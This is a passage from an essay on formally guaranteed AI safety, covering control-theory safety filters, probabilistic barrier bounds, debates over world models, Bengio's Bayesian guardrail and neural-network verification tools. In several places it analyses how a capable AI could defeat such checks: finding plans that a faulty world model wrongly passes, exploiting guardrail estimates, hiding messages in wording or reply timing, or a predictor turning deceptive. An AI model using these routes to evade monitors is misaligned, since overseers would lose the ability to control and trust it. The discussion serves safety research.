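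Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The most recent count comes from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. His count appears in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article on Israel's decision to fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same figure, but parts of that page still treat June 2019 as the future, so the figure is probably out of date and the true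 number may be higher. Other services evidently find the record convincing. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy is about to install it too.

A list of rescues is good empirical evidence that the filter works, but it is not a proof, and it omits how often the system failed or intervened unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, which is an excellent result for a fighter pilot but still leaves one crash in fifty. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, which makes sense because it protects the pilot, but a filter on an untrusted AI system could not let the AI override it.

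Control theory is unusually well suited to keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground, because the ground doesn't move, engineers know very precisely how the aircraft flies, and pulling up is nearly always the right thing to do.

### Adding chance

The barrier condition assumes that the dynamics contain no chance. When they do, no barrier may hold with certainty, and the aim becomes a probabilistic bound. The standard method uses a function B of the state that measures danger, so that high values are bad, whereas a high h was good. B has three properties:

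- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set.
- From any state outside the unsafe set, its expected value after one step is at most c higher than its present value, for some fixed c ≥ 0.

The probability of failure within T steps is then at most B(start) + cT. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) proves a theorem of this form, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the approach to Harold Kushner's work in 1967.

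The proof uses only averages. Suppose we run the system many times and, whenever a run fails, freeze its value of B at that moment. Frozen values stay fixed and the others rise by at most c per step on average, so after T steps the average value of B is at most B(start) + cT. B is at least 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in the others, so this average is at least the fraction of runs that failed. That fraction is therefore at most B(start) + cT. If B(start) is 0.001 and c is 10⁻⁶, the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is at most 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

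These numbers could describe the cart if it also had to stay within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. Suppose its sideways offset is y metres. At each step the steering halves the offset, and a bump shifts the cart sideways by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. We can use B = y², which reaches 1 at the edge of the lane. The expected value of y² after one step is y²/4 + 10⁻⁶, which is at most y² + 10⁻⁶, so c = 10⁻⁶. A cart that starts about 3.2 centimetres off centre has B(start) = 0.001, and the bound is 0.002.

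The bound of 0.001 is loose for bell-curve noise, where the true probability of failure is negligible because pushes of a millimetre hardly ever add up to a metre. It is loose because the calculation used only the average and the spread of the pushes, so it must hold for any noise that shares them. That includes a road that is perfectly smooth except for a one-in-a-million chance, at each step, of a jolt of a full metre. A cart starting in the middle of that road fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.0009995, just under the bound.

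Unless c is zero, the bound gets looser with time, and after a million steps it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) obtains tighter bounds in its examples by letting the permitted growth depend on the state. For the cart, this would account for the steering, which the simple version ignores when it replaces y²/4 with y².

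Wang and colleagues apply the barrier idea to Ψ, the probability that the system stays safe over a coming stretch of time. They limit how fast the expected value of Ψ may fall towards a chosen floor. If the floor is 0.9, Ψ is now 0.96, and the rule lets the system use up half of the remaining gap in one step, only actions that keep the expected value at 0.93 or more are allowed. They prove that a system that starts above the floor, and always has such an action available, stays above it on average. In their simulation, a car's controller estimates the road's unknown friction while driving. A language model turns the driver's wishes into a specification but takes no part in the steering. The proof requires a model of how the car responds at each level of friction and a reasonable estimate of how likely each level is.

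### Perrier's argument

Perrier thinks stochastic control, a branch of control theory, fits AI systems better than pure deduction does. Deductive methods give strong guarantees under fixed assumptions. But AI systems are noisy throughout, from the random batches of data used in training to the random choice of each word in the output, and they work among people who are hard to predict. Stochastic control represents the noise explicitly and aims for a high probability of safety. Perrier suggests that this may be more practical for language models than an absolute guarantee, and wants stochastic control to complement deductive verification.

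This approach differs less from deduction than it sounds, because the bound B(start) + cT is a theorem that a proof checker could check. Perrier's point is better read as being about which claims to prove. For a truly random system, it is often false that failure never happens, but it may be true that the probability of failure is below 0.002.

Noise is less clearly the main difficulty with a language model. The random choice of words is the part people understand best, since the network computes a probability for each candidate and ordinary software picks one at random. People can even switch the randomness off. But nobody has a usable description of how the network arrives at those probabilities in every situation it might meet. To apply the stochastic bound to the model itself, we would have to show that B rises by at most c from *every* state. This would require a limit on how likely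 the model is to do something harmful in any possible conversation, which brings back the problem of verifying a large network.

Perrier's own worked example avoids this by assuming a much simpler system:

w_{t+1} = w_t − u_t + ξ_t

y_t = cᵀw_t + v_t

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the adjustment that training makes to them, and y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. ξ and v are Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and c is now a known list of coefficients. For linear equations with Gaussian noise, textbook control theory provides the best possible controller, together with a Kalman filter, which estimates the hidden state from noisy measurements. Perrier shows how the controller and filter would fit together.

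The mathematics is standard, but the equations don't describe a language model. In them, doubling every weight doubles the toxicity score. They also leave out the user's prompt, although the same weights can produce a recipe or an insult depending on the prompt. The first equation describes training, so it is of little use for a finished model, whose weights no longer change. The controller minimises an average cost, which doesn't necessarily limit the probability of a rare disaster.

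Perrier presents the example as a toy, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed proof. Some object that language models are too large and too nonlinear for control theory. Perrier replies that engineers already use approximate models and short planning horizons for complicated systems, and that methods for uncertain systems can give useful bounds without an exact description. This is true of aircraft and power grids, where engineers have decades of measurements and know roughly how wrong their models are. No such error bounds exist yet for language models, and Perrier's list of future work begins with "tractable but faithful" models of how AI agents behave, which a guarantee would require.

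Du and Chan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems. The usual analyses of learned controllers assume that outputs stay within bounds and that small changes in input cause only limited changes in output. Language models guarantee neither. Du and Chan therefore treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance δ and assume that large ones are rare, with the probability of |δ| > ε at most some function β(ε). The system should then remain roughly stable if the rest of it tolerates disturbances. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because β still has to be justified for each application, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

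In Du and Chan's survey, the guarantee weakens as the language model controls the machine more directly. It is strongest for LLM4PLC, in which a language model writes the code for an industrial controller and conventional tools verify the code before anyone uses it. It is weaker for SayCan, in which a language model proposes steps for a robot and a second component rejects those the robot can't carry out. RT-2, a model that outputs a robot's movements directly, has essentially no guarantee. Du and Chan recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor that sets goals, with a fast, certified controller and a safety filter underneath.

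That recommendation gives up on modelling the language model, and it is the stronger version of the case for control theory.

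## Whether a guarantee can reach the physical world

A safety filter needs a model of whatever the proposed actions affect, even though it doesn't need one of the language model that proposes them. Sceptics doubt that anyone can supply such a model for the dangers that matter most. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer its two most detailed critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

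### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing system's design for every permitted input. The resulting guarantee covered errors in the design, but not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40.

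His second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. According to Ammann, he thinks predicting whether a virus is virulent would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. They chose a minimal cell because a human cell would have been too hard to simulate. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years.

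Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and its map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes and would show the brain at only a single moment.

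Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He thinks a proof that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists have not yet identified about 40 percent of the RNA in humans.

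Dickson also says that most proponents hope to guarantee a zero failure rate in the physical world. Martinez Suñe calls this unfair to the 2024 framework, which allows the specification to include probabilities of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about the framework, but Dickson's description fits some of what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about proof as the only path to controllable AGI.

### Bounds instead of predictions

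Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be right without being precise. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation* if it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If it allows nothing harmful, then the real system will do nothing harmful. It can also leave many quantities unspecified, so it doesn't need complete data about the starting state.

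For the virus, Ammann proposes comparing each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. Simulating a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius would be enough to test whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If no pair can, the virus can't infect people. The test is deliberately cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, so Dickson's standard seems too high. But the test covers only one kind of harm, and would pass a virus that attacks crops, for example. Someone would also need to establish that the simulation of each pair errs only on the safe side. Ammann wants to combine the test with a stock of antibodies against whatever it flags, and says the whole scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

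Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's article. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible, but it is a weaker guarantee than the one in their 2023 paper, where the AI that designed molecules was supposed to release only those that were provably safe for humans. The proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe, so that would depend on the board's judgement.

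How much anyone can trust a world model depends on where it came from. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by the safety each would bring if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from human scientists |
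| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is enough only for rules about outputs. Level 4 would meet part of Dickson's objection, because the best theories of physics appear completely accurate in everyday conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the computation would be immense, and hope to reduce it by building models in layers, with fluids made of molecules and molecules made of atoms. Knowing the laws of physics also isn't enough to know what a particular human cell contains.

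A system can combine rigorous models of its own sensors with weaker models of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. For complex systems like the economy, they expect that machines will have to learn the model.

Dickson expects AI to arrive too late to help with modelling and specification. He says this work, which comes before proving theorems, is harder and may need a superintelligence. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and produce surprising counterexamples, while human experts stay in charge of the result. Progress in automated proof doesn't settle this disagreement, because Dickson already grants that AI will probably help prove theorems.

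### How model error adds up

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection about complexity that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The strength of the guarantee then reflects how reliable the model is. If the model is wrong with probability ε = 10⁻⁴ at each step, a valid proof covering n = 10,000 steps supports only 37 percent confidence, by the formula given earlier, (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. To keep 99 percent confidence over that time, ε would have to be about one in a million.

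The true probability of safety may be much higher than 37 percent, because many model errors do no harm. But the formula also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened so far*. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, the strongest guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety is 1 − nε, which here is zero.

A capable AI system could make errors in the model more dangerous, because it doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose the model wrongly passes one plan in 10,000. An AI that searches through a million plans will find about a hundred that pass by mistake. If breaking the safety rules helps it reach its goal, those plans may well look the best, and the chance that it picks one could be much higher than the average error rate suggests.

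Dickson expects that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks these could still be useful, since an operator can verify the system again before each period ends. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a guarantee for 100 steps supports 99 percent confidence. But over a hundred such periods in a row, confidence falls to 37 percent, unless fresh measurements at each renewal reveal errors in the model before they do damage.

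### What a capable AI implies about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios require a predictable world, because they involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, they say, it must also be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model of the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that supports this. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to n goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They repeatedly offer it two goals of which it can pursue only one. Its choice reveals which goal it is more likely to achieve, much as a gambler's choice of bets reveals something about the odds. From enough such choices they can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

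√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with P = ½, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have learned a good model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is one in 10,000 and n is again 51, the error can be 0.002, which is twenty times P. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon need not learn about some unlikely transitions. Catastrophes are mostly unlikely transitions, so even a very competent agent can contain little information about them.

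The theorem applies to agents that fully observe a finite environment with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the partly random agents yield a less accurate model.

The theorem also doesn't remove the asymmetry between attack and defence. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs to know only one sequence that works, while a verifier has to recognise all of them. The argument from capability is good evidence that useful models of the world can exist, but weaker evidence that people will have one that covers everything they need to rule out.

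Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a reason to prefer explicit models to implicit ones, because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make any particular model accurate.

### The Bayesian guardrail

One way to deal with an uncertain model is to use many at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues design a guardrail that needs no single trusted model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the data, and one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the forecasts may outvote the one member who correctly foresees a disaster, while always following the most alarming forecast is safe but may forbid nearly everything. The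 guardrail therefore follows the most alarming forecast among the theories that are still plausible.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and choose α < δp. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

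true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's current probability. Because the true theory generated the data, this reciprocal never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's probability never falls below δp, which is more than α. The true theory then always counts as plausible, so the highest forecast among plausible theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

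For example, three theories might disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average forecast is about 1.7 percent. With α = 0.05, theory C doesn't count as plausible and the guardrail reports 5 percent. But if the three theories started out equally likely, this α supports slightly less than 85 percent confidence. For 97 percent confidence, α must be below 0.01. Theory C then counts as plausible, and the reported risk rises to 60 percent. With a million equally likely theories and 99 percent confidence, α would have to be below one in a hundred million, and the guardrail would have to take some very far-fetched theories into account.

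Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game with ten possible actions and a hidden rule that determines their rewards. If the reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the player and ends the game, so safety conflicts with reward. When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the player rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and the player died often. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

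The theorem's main assumption is that the true theory is in the collection and has a prior probability above zero. This is easy to arrange in the game, which has only 1,024 possible rules, but much harder in the physical world, where the collection would have to include a complete and correct theory. The paper leaves open how to work with partial theories, and it leaves the definition of harm to later work. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the AI proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in those estimates.

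Data can't always separate the right theory from a dangerous rival. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody *records* harm. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records. The guardrail would block the first attempt at tampering if α is small enough to keep both theories plausible and if tampering itself counts as harm under the true theory.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, examine whether the network that estimates the risk could itself become deceptive. They propose to train it on data that distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true", and never to reward it for the consequences of its predictions. They then prove that

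probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper does not measure either number but argues that both should be small, because the kind of harm it considers requires many coordinated wrong answers or very large errors, and training gives no direct signal towards them.

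The result addresses a predictor's hidden aims but not its ignorance. Safety here is relative to the best conclusions one could draw from the data, and the paper leaves open whether the data are enough to reveal the hazards. The newer guardrail also acts on a single estimate averaged over theories, so the other theories can again outweigh a correct one that is in the minority.

### Checking the model while the system runs

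A guarantee can also state the conditions under which it holds. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann gives the example of a bridge that has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing within ten years if nobody loads it with more than three tons. The calculation assumes this weight limit, which someone can enforce by weighing the lorries.

A run-time monitor for an AI system compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and hands over to a backup controller when they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example, because switching off a car's controller in traffic is unsafe. The monitor should react before the car leaves the conditions that its model covers. The backup controller then follows fewer safety rules and uses a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

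Ammann describes one such design, the *black-box simplex architecture*, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one. At each step, the system checks that the conservative controller could still bring it back to safety from its predicted state about two steps ahead. If not, the conservative controller takes over at the next step. Verification is much easier because nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run.

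A guarantee that depends on a model is more useful when something checks the model, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He still has a point, because the more a design relies on its monitor, the more its safety depends on how quickly the sensors reveal a mistake. A drone that drifts off course gives some warning, while a dangerous virus may give none until people fall ill.

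Dickson raises the related problem that someone with a valid proof about a machine may have no way of knowing whether it describes the machine in front of them, which could have a faulty part or a hidden backdoor. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, but acknowledges that this works only if people can trust the hardware.

### Whether control theory escapes the objection

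Control theory also needs a model. A barrier function relies on equations for how the state changes, so the cart with worn brakes crashes even if its safety proof comes from control theory. Methods for random systems need a model too. Bengio and colleagues contrast their guardrail with probabilistic shielding, an existing way of blocking risky actions, because the guardrail's bounds do not require knowledge of the true model.

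Control theory adds feedback, which makes some errors much less serious. Suppose a model's estimate of a drone's speed is off by 0.1 metres per second. Without new measurements, the predicted position is off by 100 metres after 1,000 seconds. If the drone measures its position every second, the error never grows much beyond 10 centimetres, apart from measurement error. The model then only has to be accurate between measurements, and the designer can allow for the remaining error with a safety margin.

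Feedback control works when sensors can measure the relevant state and the controller can still correct a mistake. An electrical grid meets both conditions reasonably well, but the release of a virus meets neither, because nobody can observe every infection or take the virus back. Control theory therefore has no special answer to Dickson's hardest examples. Like a formal proof, it would need a model of how a molecule affects a human body.

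Ammann largely accepts this limit, and thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating. He says advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up, and that secure infrastructure would leave a hostile AI or person with fewer ways to cause large-scale harm.

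He also doubts that narrow tools would stay narrow, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. Omohundro replies that people don't need AI systems with goals of their own. A powerful AI could accept only formal problems and return solutions with proofs, while verified infrastructure protects the world from AI systems that don't follow this rule. The infrastructure matters more, because Omohundro also thinks that models small enough to run on a phone may become dangerous.

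Ammann proposes a way to use a very capable AI without modelling the people who read its answers. The AI must prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of wording. It can only give the answer or decline, which lets it convey at most one bit of its own choosing. One commenter points out that the AI could still signal through how long it takes to reply. Another asks how much economically valuable work has answers of this kind. Some mathematics does, but a business plan or medical advice almost never has a single provably correct version.

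## Whether a large neural network can be verified directly

Few useful answers are provably the only correct one, so a guarantee covering most of what an AI system writes would have to cover the neural network that writes it. Researchers have been building tools to verify networks since at least 2017. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem these tools solve. A network computes a function f. Given a set X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs, decide whether

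for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice, a tool searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Most work concerns *local robustness*, as in the earlier example of a photograph whose label should stay the same under small changes. Here X contains every input within distance ε of the photograph.

### Intervals, lines and splits

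The methods are easiest to explain for networks built from the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take the tiny network

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

with x anywhere between −1 and 1. It computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove this without being told what the network computes.

*Interval bound propagation* computes the range of possible values layer by layer through the network. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The method misses this because it bounds each term separately, without recording that both depend on the same x.

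*Branch and bound* splits the problem where the bounds are too weak. If x ≥ 0, the second term is zero and y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, the first term is zero and y = −x ≤ 1. The two halves cover every case, so y ≤ 1.

There is also a way to do it without splitting. A method called CROWN bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of by numbers. If the input of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with zero in between, then

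relu(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

the line that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add them, x cancels and y ≤ 1.

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Suppose training has produced two identical neurons whose outputs cancel, so that y = relu(x) − relu(x), which is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, the first relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second is at least λx for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Even the best choice, λ = ½, only gives y ≤ ½. Splitting the range of x at zero and bounding each half separately gives the exact answer, y = 0.

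| Network | Intervals | Lines | After a split | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| relu(x) − relu(x) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The best tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, for example, first adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as it can. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem into branches and works on thousands of them at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Such a tool is sound even without splitting, but it is complete only with splitting and enough time.

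### Why the worst case is exponential

A ReLU is linear once we know the sign of its input. Bounds on that input often determine the sign, so we don't need to consider the positive and negative cases separately. If n neurons remain undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so each additional undecided neuron can double the work. Within each combination the whole network is linear, and standard methods can solve it exactly.

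A clever tool skips most of these cases, but probably no tool can always do so. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier by Guy Katz and colleagues, with the proof that the problem is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the famously hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

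The translation can make each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", we add the neuron relu(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false (a and b are 0 and c is 1) and 0 otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes all these neurons output 0. To rule out inputs like 0.5, which are neither true nor false, we give each variable two more neurons that compute relu(x) − relu(2x − 1), and we require the result to be 0. It is 0 when x is 0 or 1 but positive in between. A tool that verified every ReLU network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

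A counterexample to a claimed property of a network is always easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof that no counterexample exists may be enormously long. If the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then in any proof system some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A superhuman AI prover would help find proofs, but it couldn't produce a short proof where none exists.

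All of this concerns the worst case, and it makes verification slow rather than impossible. Rice's theorem, which is about programs in general, is a separate objection. The networks people train can be much easier to verify. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In the early work, verifying one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 standard questions about ACAS Xu within a limit of about two minutes per question, and α,β-CROWN settled many of them in only about two seconds each.

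### What the tools can verify

That result comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for each right answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

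| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

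The percentages aren't typical success rates, because the people who propose the questions often remove the easy ones. For the classifiers with 100 and 200 categories, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

VGG16 is the largest network in the table and the best evidence that size alone doesn't prevent verification. Each of its 18 questions is whether small changes to an image, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, can alter the label. The difficulty depends on how many neurons stay undecided, which depends on how far the input may move. If the permitted change is tiny, nearly every neuron's sign is fixed and even a large network behaves almost like a linear function. But each proof then covers only small changes to one image, and a new image needs a new proof, which can't be prepared before the image exists. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges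 of speeds, distances and angles, but ACAS Xu has only five inputs.

Vibecheck took second place. A small team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the judges counted none of its answers as wrong. This supports the expectation that AI will speed up the engineering, though better engineering doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

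The judges counted wrong answers against eight of the thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Some of the totals reflect ordinary bugs. Agate, for example, had 955 wrong answers, largely because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted.

A tool must produce any counterexample it reports, but it can report a proof without producing one. The judges accept that claim unless a rival finds a valid counterexample. So far, most of these results are not the kind of certificate Tegmark and Omohundro need, because accepting them means trusting a large and complicated program. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

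For example, on the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT may have been right, but the set's designers had already removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample. A tool that always answered "holds", even when that was wrong, would probably have got the same score. ACT had ten answers marked wrong on other sets.

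### Transformers

The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made the two vision transformers shallow and narrow, with two layers in one and three in the other, and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler component. Each colour value could change by at most one brightness level out of 255. Even so, the winner left 77 of the 200 questions open.

Transformers are harder to verify because of *attention*, the operation by which each word or image patch draws information from the others. A ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, a query q and a key k. Splitting into cases by sign eventually reduces a ReLU network to linear problems, but the product qk stays nonlinear whatever the signs of q and k. A verifier must also bound softmax, the curved function that turns these products into proportions.

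*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bounds on the product qk. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. The earlier method always uses one particular flat upper bound, here qk ≤ q, although qk ≤ k is equally valid. If q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, and the two bounds give 0.9 and 0.1. Using the smaller bound at each point would be more precise, but the minimum of two planes has a crease where they meet, and the number of creases would grow exponentially through the layers.

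The smaller of the two equals q − relu(q − k), so the verifier can treat the crease as one more ReLU and apply the line bounds that researchers have spent years improving. Liu and colleagues tried this on ten models, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model, with 140 questions for each. On most questions, their method proved robustness for larger changes than the earlier method could, though it took longer. The models classify the sentiment of text rather than generate it. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

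### The gap in size and the gap in specification

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. If Tegmark's figure of about a trillion parameters is right, a frontier model is about 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer.

Memory is part of the problem, because standard implementations keep the weights and the coefficients of all the line bounds on a single GPU. The weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, their implementation had to fall back on intervals in places. This made no real difference to the bounds in a two-layer network but moved them by more than 700 in a six-layer network. A second scheme, which splits only the storage of the weights,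 left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks.

So the memory problem seems solvable with more hardware. Bounds that get looser with depth are a harder problem. If every layer doubled the width of an interval, a hundred layers would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Line bounds grow more slowly, but they also loosen with each layer. Splitting neurons can make up for this, but the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of neurons split.

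More computing power would not close the gap in specification, because someone still has to define the set of inputs X and the property ψ mathematically. For a picture, "change no pixel by more than one level" is precise, but real pictures mostly change in other ways. *Science of Safe AI* gives the examples of rain, fog and people altering the scene. For a language model, X would have to include every way of asking for something, and ψ is often a property that people recognise but can't define.

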